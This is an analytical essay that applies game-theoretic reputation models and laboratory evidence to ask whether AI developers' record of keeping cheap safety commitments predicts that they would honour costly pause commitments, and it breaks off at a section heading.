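# Reputation models in which firms keep small promises and defect when stakes are large

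## The argument and the terms it needs

Reputation models belong to game theory, the mathematical study of how people and firms act when each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Economists have used them since the early 1980s to describe actors who behave well partly so that others will trust them later. Such an actor may keep every small promise for years and then break a large one. Suppose an AI company has published its safety reports on time for three years. It then trains a model worth billions that crosses a danger threshold at which the company had promised to stop. How much should three years of punctual reports raise anyone's confidence that it will stop?

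People who follow the industry already disagree about this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders now expected some effort from the company "but nothing that would much interfere with business plans". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that November, writing that "Our track record validates the overall strategy" (quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He cited occasions when, he said, Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its commercial lead. His claim is about expensive choices, so a record of punctual reports could not support it.

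### Promises to publish and promises to pause

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models about as capable as the best in existence, or more so. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, which sets out the abilities that would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them, and the safeguards it will put in place before going further. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers listed most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. The threshold for a dangerous ability is usually described in a sentence. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate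 science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons.

Frameworks contain some promises that are much harder to keep than others. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text that sixteen companies agreed to in May 2024, has the easiest and the hardest within a few paragraphs of each other. The companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, which takes some months of a policy team's time. They also promised, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing could keep its risks below the thresholds they had set, which could mean giving up the product.

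A cheap commitment is a promise that costs a firm little to keep, while a pause or withholding commitment is a promise to stop developing a model or not to release it. Pause and withholding commitments are less common, and their wording varies. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Microsoft said it would pause both until its safeguards caught up with the risk. OpenAI said it would halt further development of a model at its "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards, though its chief executive or a designee makes the final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. NVIDIA mentioned only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

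Anthropic has treated the two kinds of promise differently in its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and added new reporting duties, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires the company to publish Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. In the same document, Anthropic sets out the protections it thinks the whole industry should have at each threshold, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The person who led the rewrite conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have taken the older policy for a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

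The law now gives firms more reason to keep the small promise. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### A garage and its customer

The terms are easier to learn from an example that doesn't involve AI. A driver who has just moved to a new town needs a garage. When she pays, she can't tell whether the mechanic changed the oil or only charged her for it, but she will find out later.

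Game theorists model the customer's problem by assuming that garages come in *types*. A committed type does honest work even when cheating would be profitable. An opportunist does honest work only when it is profitable, counting the value of her future business. The customer doesn't know which type she has found, but she has a *prior*, the probability she gives to "committed" before her first visit, perhaps based on experience with other garages. She revises this probability after each visit, and the revised probability is the garage's *reputation*, written *p*.

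She revises her odds that the garage is committed by Bayes' rule. For each thing she observes, she multiplies her odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable that observation would be from a committed garage than from an opportunist. If both types would have done the same thing, the ratio is one and her odds don't change, however many times she sees it.

So she needs to know what an opportunist would do. Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, uses payoffs that fit the case. An honest job earns the seller 5. A bad job at the price of a good one earns 10. A customer who has left for good earns the seller nothing. The *temptation*, the immediate gain from cheating instead of working honestly, is therefore 5. Against it stands the *future value of trust*, *V*, which is everything the garage would earn from her later visits and would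 lose by cheating now. Money next year is worth less to the owner than money today, and the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the owner gives to a payoff one period later. If she would otherwise come back indefinitely,

V = 5δ + 5δ² + 5δ³ + … = 5δ / (1 − δ).

When δ is 0.5, *V* is 5 and the owner is indifferent between cheating and being honest, which is the break-even point in Rasmussen's calculation. When δ is 0.9, *V* is 45, so cheating on an oil change would lose the owner much more than it gained.

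An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone. Here is one: the patient garage works honestly, and the motorist returns until it cheats her and never afterwards. It isn't the only one. A garage that always cheats and a motorist who stays away are also in equilibrium, and Rasmussen stresses that when a game has no last round and the players are patient, almost any pattern of conduct can be part of some equilibrium. A model of this kind shows what could hold together, given what people expect of each other. It is a poor forecast until someone has justified those expectations. (If everyone knows which visit is the last, honest work can unravel from the end backwards, a difficulty that Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, addressed by adding a little uncertainty about the players' payoffs.)

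A patient opportunist therefore does oil changes as honestly as a committed garage does. The types *pool*, meaning that they act alike, so the motorist can't tell from three years of honest oil changes which type she has. When her gearbox fails, the *stake*, which is the size of what is at issue in one promise, becomes far larger. Suppose the owner would gain 60 by cheating, while her future custom is worth 45. The opportunist cheats and the committed garage does not, so the types *separate*, but only after the motorist has paid.

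Rasmussen distinguishes two meanings economists give to a good reputation. A firm may have one because it keeps its quality up for fear of losing customers, or because it has shown that it would do so even if nothing bad followed from letting quality slip. The motorist's three years are good evidence of the first kind of reputation, but she needs the second kind for the gearbox.

A firm will also protect trust only if that trust is worth something to it. In the model of product quality that Rasmussen adapts from the economists Klein and Leffler, a firm that spends *c* on making a good product must be able to charge at least (1 + *r*)*c* for it, where *r* is the discount rate. If good work costs 100 and *r* is 10 percent, the price must be at least 110, because at 100 the firm earns no profit that it could lose by cheating. An AI developer's equivalent of that margin may come from recruiting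 as well as from customers. Amodei wrote, in the essay that thezvi discusses, that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice.

### The argument in numbered premises

Put the developer in the garage's place and the argument runs as follows.

1. A frontier developer may be a committed type or an opportunist, and outsiders cannot see which.
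2. Keeping cheap promises, such as publishing a safety report on time, pays for both types.
3. A clean record on cheap promises therefore barely separates the types. The likelihood ratio stays close to one, and the developer's reputation stays close to the prior.
4. At a pause threshold, the temptation exceeds the future value of trust.
5. An opportunist would break its promise there.

Conclusion: a clean record on cheap commitments gives little reassurance that the developer would pause development, or withhold a model, at great cost.

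The argument does not imply that any developer will defect. If the premises hold, only a committed type stops at the threshold, so the probability that a developer stops is the probability that it is committed, and the record has hardly changed that probability. A reader who began at 80 percent and one who began at 10 percent should both still be near where they started. They can read the same three years of reports and still disagree without either of them misreading the reports.

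Different kinds of evidence bear on each premise. Premise 1 divides developers into two types, and some may fit neither. In the July 2026 policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It has therefore made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. A developer that sincerely held this view would not be an opportunist in the sense above, but it would stop at the threshold only if its competitors stopped too. Signs that a company's conduct changes with its board or chief executive would also count against premise 1, because a company's record is a guide to its type only if the type lasts.

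Premise 2 says that keeping small promises benefits every developer, which could be checked promise by promise. If developers often break small promises when keeping them is inconvenient, the premise is false, and a spotless record would be more informative than the argument allows. (Anthropic (2026), in its log of policy changes, records that it once finished a round of evaluations three days late. Either type of developer could have a delay that small.) A report can also be easy to publish but damaging to fill in honestly. An opportunist would prefer to leave out admissions that drive away customers or attract regulators, so evidence that developers regularly make them would move the likelihood ratio in premise 3 away from one.

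Premise 4 compares two sums of money, and the evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI cited the competitive cost of pausing its most capable models in September 2026 as a reason for industry-wide standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" when Anthropic postponed the general release of new frontier models, at a time when the stock market valued the company at about $1.3 trillion. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. If investors reward a delay, the temptation to skip one is smaller than the lost sales suggest. An agreement among rivals would reduce it further, because a developer that pauses when its rivals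 do does not fall behind. Customers and governments might also value trust most just when models become dangerous, which would raise the other sum in the comparison.

This also makes an actual pause harder to interpret than it looks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the company's own account of pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Either OpenAI is a committed type and gave up a lot by pausing, or it gave up less than premise 4 assumes.

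Premise 5 follows from premise 4 only if the opportunist does the sum correctly and is free to act on the answer. Experiments in which people keep promises that the models predict they would break would count against the first condition. Anything that stops the company from acting on its answer, such as staff who refuse to continue or a court that enforces the published framework, would count against the second. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Where the law requires this and is enforced, a developer's type matters much less.

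Unlike the garage, a developer may also be able to change its promise before it falls due. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and under the Seoul text companies' approaches "may evolve", provided the companies explain the changes publicly. Some revisions correct real mistakes, but for the purposes of premise 5, an opportunist that deletes a pause commitment in order to go ahead has defected just as much as one that ignores it.

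## Reputation when the end is known

A garage that expects its customer to keep coming back indefinitely always has future business to protect. But many relationships have a known end, which creates a puzzle for theories of reputation. Selten (1978) set out this puzzle in *The chain store paradox* with a story about shops.

A chain has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one local firm can open a rival shop. The 20 firms decide one after another, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. When a rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war. A price war costs the chain more than sharing would, and it leaves the rival worse off than if it had never opened. The chain earns most in a town where no rival opens.

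In the twentieth and last town, the chain has no reason to pay for a price war, because no later rival is watching. It will share the market, and the twentieth firm, which can work this out, will open. A price war in the nineteenth town could pay only by keeping the twentieth firm out, and that firm will open regardless. So the chain shares the nineteenth town too, and the nineteenth firm opens. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Game theorists call this *backward induction*, and it implies that all 20 firms open and the chain never fights. Most people would instead advise the chain to fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest.

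Selten accepted the logic but did not believe people would follow it. He expected even well-informed players to fight early rivals and said he would do the same in the chain's place. He tried to explain this behavior by the limits of human reasoning.

Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, blamed the story's assumptions about knowledge instead. The story makes it *common knowledge* that sharing is the chain's best reply, meaning that every firm knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. A firm that certain can learn nothing from the chain's conduct, so the chain can't build a reputation. The firm could watch 19 price wars and still expect the chain to share the market in the twentieth town.

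### A small doubt about the chain

Kreps and Wilson kept the known end but made the rivals uncertain about the chain's preferences. The rivals think there is a small probability *p* that the chain is "strong", the committed type, which prefers a price war to sharing the market. Otherwise it is "weak", the opportunist, with the ordinary preferences of Selten's story. The payoffs in each town are as follows, where *a* is greater than 1 and *b* lies between 0 and 1.

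| What happens | Rival firm | Weak chain | Strong chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm stays out | 0 | *a* | *a* |
| The firm opens and the chain shares | *b* | 0 | −1 |
| The firm opens and the chain fights | *b* − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Stage numbers count down to 1 at the last town, so *n* firms, including the current one, have yet to decide at stage *n*.

At stage 1, a weak chain shares and a strong chain fights, so a firm that opens has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)*b* + *p*(*b* − 1) = *b* − *p*. It opens if *p* is below *b* and stays out if *p* is above it.

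Stage 2 is harder, because a weak chain still has one more rival to deter. Suppose *p* is below *b*. If a weak chain always fought at stage 2, the last firm would learn nothing from a price war, *p* would stay below *b*, and the firm would open anyway, so the fight would be wasted. If a weak chain never fought at stage 2, a price war would convince the last firm that the chain was strong and keep it out, so a weak chain would gain by fighting. A weak chain therefore fights some of the time, with a probability that leaves its reputation at exactly *b* after a price war. The last firm is then indifferent, and in equilibrium it stays out with probability 1/*a*. That makes the weak chain indifferent too, since a price war costs it 1 and gives it a 1/*a* chance of earning *a*.

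By Bayes' rule, the chain's reputation after a price war is *p* divided by the total probability of a price war across both types. This equals *b* only if that probability is *p*/*b*. The firm at stage 2 opens only if a price war is less likely than *b*, so it opens only if *p* is below *b*². The same argument applies to the earlier stages, so the firm at stage *n* opens if the chain's reputation is below *b*ⁿ and stays out if it is above.

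A weak chain's rule follows from the same calculation. If its reputation is already at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹, the threshold for the next stage, it fights any firm that opens. If its reputation is lower, it fights with probability

*p*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹) / [(1 − *p*)*b*ⁿ⁻¹],

which is zero at the last stage.

Kreps and Wilson work through the case where *p* is 1/10 and *b* is 1/2. The thresholds are then 1/2 at stage 1, 1/4 at stage 2, 1/8 at stage 3 and 1/16 at stage 4.

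At stage 5 and before, even a weak chain would certainly fight, so no firm opens and no price war happens. At stage 4, a weak chain would fight with probability 7/9. Including the possibility that the chain is strong, the chance of a price war is 80 percent. Opening is worthwhile only if that chance is below 50 percent, so the firm stays out.

At stage 3 the chain's reputation of 1/10 is below the threshold of 1/8, so the firm opens. A strong chain always fights and a weak one fights with probability 1/3, so the probability of a price war is 1/10 + (9/10 × 1/3), or 4/10. If the chain shares, everyone learns that it is weak, and the last two firms open unopposed. If it fights, its reputation rises to 1/10 divided by 4/10, or 1/4. The likelihood ratio is three, because a strong chain is three times as likely to fight as a weak one.

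A reputation of 1/4 is exactly the threshold at stage 2, so the next firm might open or might not. If it opens, a weak chain again fights with probability 1/3, and a price war lifts the chain's reputation to 1/2. The last firm is then indifferent as well. If it opens, a weak chain finally shares. (If the firm at stage 2 stays out, nobody learns anything. The chain's reputation is still 1/4 at stage 1, where the threshold is 1/2, and the last firm opens.)

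With *b* still at 1/2, even a prior of one in a thousand deters every firm while more than ten stages remain, because (1/2)¹⁰ is less than 1/1,000. Adding towns does not lead to more price wars. With a prior of 1/10, only the last three firms ever have reason to open, whether the chain operates in 20 towns or 2,000.

Milgrom and Roberts, writing in the same 1982 journal issue as Kreps and Wilson, reached a similar result by assuming that rivals were unsure about something else. In their model, a price war certainly costs the chain more than sharing the market, but rivals see a small probability that the chain follows a fixed rule, such as fighting every rival. They also found that a reputation is worth more, and a firm will spend more to build one, when more dealings lie ahead and when the firm is more patient.

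### What the result depends on

A weak chain will fight the first challenger only if it cares enough about later towns. Kreps and Wilson show that if the discount factor δ is below 1/(*a* + 1), a weak chain gives in to that challenger however many towns remain. By the garage owner's calculation, even an endless run of towns without a rival would be worth only δ*a*/(1 − δ) to the chain, which at such a low δ is less than the price war's cost of 1.

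The other side must also have little reputation of its own to build. Kreps and Wilson analyse a second game in which one rival meets the chain repeatedly, and the chain isn't sure whether the rival would put up with price wars for ever. Both sides now have a reason to look stubborn. They fight a war of attrition, with a small chance in each round that one gives in, and both can lose money for a long time before that happens.

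The two economists admitted that they had made reputations very fragile. If the chain shares a market once, the firms treat it as weak from then on, which makes a clean record more valuable than it would be if the firms forgave lapses. Their deeper worry was about the doubt itself, because they suspected that an analyst could get almost any behaviour out of a model like this by choosing the right small doubt, and they thought game theory could not help with that choice. The argument about AI developers has the same problem, because an observer who suspects that a developer would stop alone has a different game in mind from one who suspects that it would stop only alongside its rivals.

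However, reputation can still matter when every firm knows that the chain is weak, if they aren't sure that the other firms know. A weak chain may then fight early rivals to appear strong, and firms that expect this stay out. Backward induction needs complete certainty, including about what other firms know, and this is probably rare in practice.

### From price wars to promises

A promise can have the same structure. One party, the *trustor*, decides whether to rely on another, the *trustee*, who then keeps the promise or breaks it. Keeping it is like fighting a price war, since the trustee gives up something now to protect later income. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson applied the idea to cooperation. In a prisoners' dilemma, each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, though both would be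 better off if neither cheated. If the players know which round is last, backward induction implies that they cheat in every round. The four economists showed that a small chance of facing a cooperative type can be enough to make selfish players cooperate in the early rounds.

A chain store with a good reputation has no record of fighting, because no rivals challenge it. Trustors repeatedly rely on a trustee with a good reputation, so the trustee builds up a long record of kept promises. In the early rounds, however, the types pool, and trustees who would defect later also keep their promises. The trustee's record from those rounds is therefore no more informative than the chain store's lack of one.

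In a laboratory experiment reported in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988), a borrower met eight lenders in turn, each of whom knew how the borrower had treated the earlier ones. A lender who made no loan earned 10 francs, a laboratory currency later exchanged for dollars. A lender who made a loan earned 40 if the borrower repaid and lost 100 if the borrower defaulted. An ordinary borrower, who corresponds to the opportunist, earned 60 by repaying, 150 by defaulting and 10 if the lender refused the loan. The experimenters also created some committed borrowers by paying them 60 for repaying and nothing for defaulting.

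A lender with these payoffs needs a repayment chance of at least 11/14, or about 79 percent. This replaces *b*, so the threshold for lending with *n* loans left is (11/14)ⁿ. When 33 percent of borrowers are committed, Kreps and Wilson's method gives the numbers below, where the reputations are for a borrower who has repaid every earlier loan.

| Loan | Temptation | Future value of trust | Reputation before the loan | Chance that an opportunist repays |
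|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 240 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 190 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 140 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 90 | 90 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 90 | 90 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 90 | 90 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 90 | 90 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 90 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

The first three repayments don't change the borrower's reputation, which illustrates premise 3. The fourth raises it a little, because one opportunist in five would have defaulted, and the seventh raises it much more. By the eighth loan the borrower has a reputation of 0.79, and all of the increase came from loans on which an opportunist might well have defaulted. A record therefore has value in this model, but how much depends on how many of its promises an opportunist would have broken, and its length is a poor guide to that.

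The eighth loan is the same size as the first, and the opportunist would gain 90 by defaulting on any of them. He repays at first because trust is worth up to 240 to him, and defaults at the end because it is then worth nothing. The chain store likewise faces the same payoffs in every town. In these models, betrayal occurs because little or no future business remains, even though the stakes have not grown.

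Premise 4 describes a different situation, in which the relationship may last for years but one temptation is large enough to outweigh the value of continuing it. Supporting that premise requires a model that has unequal stakes and doesn't depend on a known end, since nobody has announced a last round of AI development. The chain-store logic would apply directly to a developer whose leaders believed that their next model would settle the competition for good. Like a borrower facing the eighth lender, they would have no later rounds in which a good reputation could help them, whatever the size of the stakes.

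### Lending in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt had participants play the eight-loan game many times so they could get used to it. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, describes the design and reanalyses the data. In three experiments 10 percent of borrowers were committed, and in three others 33 percent were. Participants knew the percentage. Camerer and Weigelt concentrated on the last two-thirds of the games because they thought people were still learning in the first third.

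The general pattern matched the equilibrium. Camerer, Ho and Chong report that experienced lenders always lent in the early periods and rarely in the late ones. Ordinary borrowers mostly repaid at first, but their default rate rose almost without interruption as the end approached. Honesty or greed alone would be hard to accept as an explanation, because the same people repaid early and defaulted later.

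The details matched the theory less well. Ordinary borrowers repaid more often than predicted and kept repaying until later in the game. Some lenders also lent to a borrower who had already defaulted, which nobody does in the equilibrium.

Camerer and Weigelt thought the lenders came to the experiment already believing that some borrowers would repay even though the payoffs favoured default. They called this belief a "homemade prior" and put it at 17 percent. Such a belief would raise a borrower's starting reputation and let an opportunist wait longer before defaulting. In the game tabulated above, if lenders think that 17 percent of the ordinary borrowers will behave like committed ones, the starting reputation rises from 0.33 to 0.44, and the first loan on which an opportunist might default moves from the fourth to the fifth.

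The estimate of 17 percent was almost the same in the 10 percent and 33 percent designs. Camerer and Weigelt then ran further experiments with no committed borrowers, and again 17 percent fitted best. Schmidt points out that this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they had worked out each estimate from a single period of the game, the first in which many borrowers defaulted. When he fitted several versions of the theory to all the periods, some of the modifications explained the departures quite well, but the amount of modification needed varied between designs.

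Schmidt's results for the experiments without committed borrowers are the most damaging to the unmodified theory, which predicts no lending there because backward induction applies in full. For the first two-thirds of the games, the unmodified theory fit best when he treated every move as random. His most flexible model did much better. It classed 45 percent of moves as random in the first third of the games and 17 percent in the last third, and this drop also supports the idea that people were learning.

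He suggests that lenders might forgive a default because they can't tell whether the debtor is dishonest or the cheque got lost in the post. If lenders think that borrowers sometimes default by mistake, a borrower can survive one default if their reputation is strong, but not if it is weak.

### When the temptation changes

Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, ran a sharper test. They began with payoffs that Camerer and Weigelt had used and got similar results, then reduced what an ordinary borrower could earn by defaulting.

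Contrary to common sense, lenders in the equilibrium lend less readily when borrowers have less to gain from cheating them, because each side's mixed behaviour has to keep the *other* side indifferent. From the fifth loan onwards in the game above, lenders lend with probability (150 − 60)/(150 − 10), or 0.64, because that chance of another loan makes an opportunist indifferent between repaying and defaulting. If a default earned only 100, the opportunist would need less encouragement to repay, and the probability would fall to (100 − 60)/(100 − 10), or 0.44. The opportunist's own chance of repaying should not change, since it depends only on the lenders' payoffs.

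Neither prediction held. Neral and Ochs found that participants responded systematically to the new payoffs, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted, and a homemade prior could not account for the response. The comparison with the earlier experiments is imperfect because, as Schmidt notes, borrowers in the new experiments dealt with one lender for six periods instead of eight lenders in turn, so the lender could also influence the borrower's behavior. But the new experiments used this design with both sets of payoffs, so it can't easily explain why the response to the change in payoffs contradicted the theory.

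This counts against the exact probabilities in the table more than against the argument about AI developers. Premise 5 doesn't require anyone to mix at precise rates, and the rising default rates support it. But the participants were playing for small sums, so the laboratory results can't show how a board of directors would behave with billions at stake.

A test of the original chain-store game also gave mixed results. In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had one participant play a monopolist who faced eight rivals in succession. Weak monopolists often fought all the early entrants. As Selten had expected of real people, they did so even in sessions where the experimenters had not created any strong monopolists, and so had not introduced the doubt about the monopolist's strength that the theory needs. But Jung and colleagues rejected several specific predictions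 of Kreps and Wilson's model.

Camerer and colleagues offer an explanation that does without most of the Bayesian calculation. They suggest that many lenders learn from past payoffs, and that far-sighted borrowers exploit this by "teaching" them. Such a borrower repays early loans so that lenders will keep lending, and stops repaying when teaching no longer benefits him. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) tested the idea on about 25,000 observations from 28 sessions of lending and chain-store games. The researchers first measured the share of honest or aggressive people directly, using games that participants played only once, so they did not have to infer a homemade prior afterwards. The teaching model fitted the data modestly better than an equilibrium model in which players make errors.

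The difference matters to anyone who judges a trustee by its record. A strict Bayesian learns nothing from the first three repaid loans in the table, but a lender who learns by habit becomes more confident with each of them, and an opportunist exploits that unearned confidence at the end. The participants were not badly fooled, though, and gave extremely accurate answers when the researchers asked what they expected others to do. They had watched many borrowers reach the eighth loan, whereas outsiders have seen very few AI developers reach a threshold at which they had promised to stop.

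## Why a large stake can break a promise that small stakes could not

Premise 4 needs a model with unequal stakes and no known end, and the garage can supply one.

### The most an opportunist will give up

Take a garage with simpler payoffs than before. On a job with stake *s*, honest work earns the owner *s*. Cheating earns him 2*s*, but his customers find out and he earns nothing from them again. The temptation is the difference, which is *s*. If he stays honest, he expects an endless run of ordinary jobs, each with a stake of 1. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the future value of trust is

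V = 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

He compares *s* + 9 with 2*s*, so he stays honest as long as *s* is no more than 9. In general, an opportunist keeps a promise when

temptation ≤ V.

(Economists often write δV on the right, because they value the later income as of the next period. It is then worth 10, and 0.9 × 10 is again 9.)

The owner would gain only 1 by cheating on an ordinary job, so he may do hundreds of them honestly. Then someone brings in a job with a stake of 20. Honest work would be worth 29 to him, 20 from the job and 9 from keeping his customers' trust, while cheating would be worth 40, so he cheats. His preferences haven't changed. If he was an opportunist, his record showed only that trust was worth at least 1 to him. A motorist who worked this out would take the big job elsewhere unless she thought he was probably committed to honesty, but the public can't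 opt out of an AI model's risks in the same way.

Now suppose that cheating on the big job would also give the owner an even chance of buying the only other garage in town. If he succeeds, people will have to bring him their cars whether they trust him or not, and he will go on earning 1 from each ordinary job. He would therefore lose the 9 only half the time, so *V* falls to 4.5, and so does the largest stake on which he stays honest. If he were certain to succeed, he would cheat at any stake.

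### Three causes of defection

People often fail to distinguish three reasons for breaking a promise. The owner might cheat because he retires tomorrow, because one job is unusually valuable, or because cheating could mean he no longer needs anyone's trust. The condition fails for a different reason in each case.

| Why the owner cheats | Temptation | V | Would more patience keep him honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
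| This is his last job | 1 | 0 | No |
| The job is unusually large | 20 | 9 | Yes, if δ is at least 0.953 |
| Cheating has an even chance of freeing him from the need for trust | 5 | 4.5 | Yes, if δ is at least 0.91, but never if success is certain |

A person can reach their last period long before their institution does. In the model of *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), junior agents behave well partly to get better treatment once they are senior, and senior agents who aren't honest by nature defect because nobody will deal with them again. A chief executive who is about to leave could be in the same position, even if the company will last for decades.

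A deposit can prevent defection in the final period, even though patience can't. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) analyses schemes in which players put down a sum that they get back if they cooperate. The sum must be at least as large as the temptation in the final period, however patient the players are and however many periods come before it. A smaller deposit is enough for the unusually large job, because defecting would also lose the owner future business worth 9. The temptation is 20, so a deposit of 11 would cover the difference.

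Premise 4 could be true of an AI developer for any of these reasons, and each needs different evidence. Forecasts of a model's revenue help show whether the stake is unusually large, but they are little use for judging whether the winner of a race could do without the trust of customers, staff and regulators. That depends on whether advanced AI would end the repeated game.

### What patience guarantees

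A well-known theorem seems to suggest the opposite. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) considers one long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all earlier play. The long-lived player's *Stackelberg action* is the one it would most like to commit to. If the opponents assign any positive probability to a type that always takes this action, a patient enough opportunist can earn almost as much as if they were sure it would take that action.

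The opportunist does this by imitating the committed type indefinitely. Suppose customers trust a seller only if they think good work is at least as likely as bad, and that the seller's reputation, the probability they assign to its being the committed type, starts at 0.01. A sceptical customer gives good work less than an even chance, so when good work follows, Bayes' rule more than doubles the seller's reputation. Six doublings take it from 0.01 to 0.64, and a seventh would take it past 1, which is impossible. So at most six customers can be sceptical, no matter how long the seller stays in business, and six bad periods matter little to a seller who is patient enough.

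The theorem that imitation pays for ever assumes the same payoffs in every period, so no single period can matter much to a very patient player. When stakes are unequal, one period can matter enough for an opportunist to break a large promise. The garage owner will do the job with a stake of 20 honestly if his δ is at least 0.953, but a stake of 1,000 would require a δ of 0.999. For any given stake, some degree of patience is enough to keep the owner honest, as long as he will still need trust afterwards, but a real firm may not be that patient.

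The garage may also go out of business. If it has a one-in-ten chance of closing before each future job, *V* can't rise above 9 even if the owner values next year's money as much as today's, because he may not be in business to earn it.

Levine and Fudenberg also note that the theorem must be modified when the players don't move simultaneously, because the opponents may be unable to tell some strategies apart. In the garage's case, a motorist who stays away never sees whether the garage would have done honest work, so a distrusted garage may get no chance to prove itself.

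Finally, the theorem is about what the patient player earns, not how it behaves. Pei and Li point out in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) that economists had studied behavior less. A seller could cheat now and then and still earn nearly as much on average as a trusted, committed one.

### Cartels in a boom

The standard model of a temptation that varies during an ongoing relationship is about price-fixing. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) studies firms that keep prices high without a contract because each expects retaliation if it undercuts the others.

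In each period, all *N* firms see how strong demand is and then set their prices. If they hold the monopoly price, each earns a profit of Π. A firm that goes slightly below that price takes the whole market and earns about *N*Π, a gain of about (*N* − 1)Π. Its rivals sell at cost from then on, so it makes no further profit and loses *K*, the discounted value of the profits it could have expected from cooperating. Rotemberg and Saloner assume that demand in one period is independent of demand in the next, so *K* is the same in a boom as in a slump. The gain from undercutting is larger in a boom because Π is larger. Above some level of demand, the gain exceeds *K*, and the firms can no longer hold the monopoly price.

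With two firms, undercutting doubles a firm's profit, just as cheating did for the garage owner. Suppose a one-off boom would let each firm earn 20 at the monopoly price, while later periods are worth 1 each and δ is 0.9. Undercutting would then gain a firm another 20, but *K* is only 9, so the monopoly price would collapse. If the firms foresee this, they can lower the price until each earns 9. Undercutting would then gain a firm only another 9, which is no more than *K*, so neither defects. If they can choose only between the monopoly price and all-out competition, the boom does lead to a price war.

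Customers gain when a cartel weakens its promise in this way, but when an AI developer weakens a pause commitment, the people who relied on it lose protection.

Large temptations are less likely to break a promise if they recur. Suppose that a boom worth 20 arrives on average once in ten periods. Later periods are worth 2.9 each on average and *K* is 26.1, so the two firms can hold the monopoly price even in the boom. A stake breaks the promise only if it is large *compared with what comes later*. This complicates premise 4, because a developer that expects many more models as valuable as the current one has more to lose by breaking its promise now. How fast the stakes grow therefore matters as well as how large they are.

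The evidence for price wars in booms is suggestive at best. One of Rotemberg and Saloner's cases is the 1955 boom in the American car industry, when production rose by 45 percent before falling by 44 percent the next year. The economist Timothy Bresnahan found that competitive pricing fitted the data for 1955, while collusion fitted 1954 and 1956.

Their other main case is a cartel of railways between Chicago and New York in the 1880s. Its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when the railways carried between 5.1 and 7.7 million bushels of wheat. In the other four years from 1880 to 1886 they carried between 2.2 and 4.1 million. But cheap rail fares would have drawn wheat away from the lake boats, so the price wars may have caused some of that traffic. How long the rival lake route was closed is better evidence, because price wars couldn't affect it. The Straits of Mackinac were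 closed longest in 1881 and 1885, as the theory would suggest. But they were closed for 58 days in both 1883 and 1884, and only 1884 had a price war.

*Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a broader study of American manufacturing, found little evidence of price wars in either booms or recessions. But prices in high-margin industries moved against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, which fits the milder prediction that cartels moderate their prices in booms. If that prediction is right, firms facing a large temptation may scale down their agreements more often than they openly break them.

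### When every type is tempted

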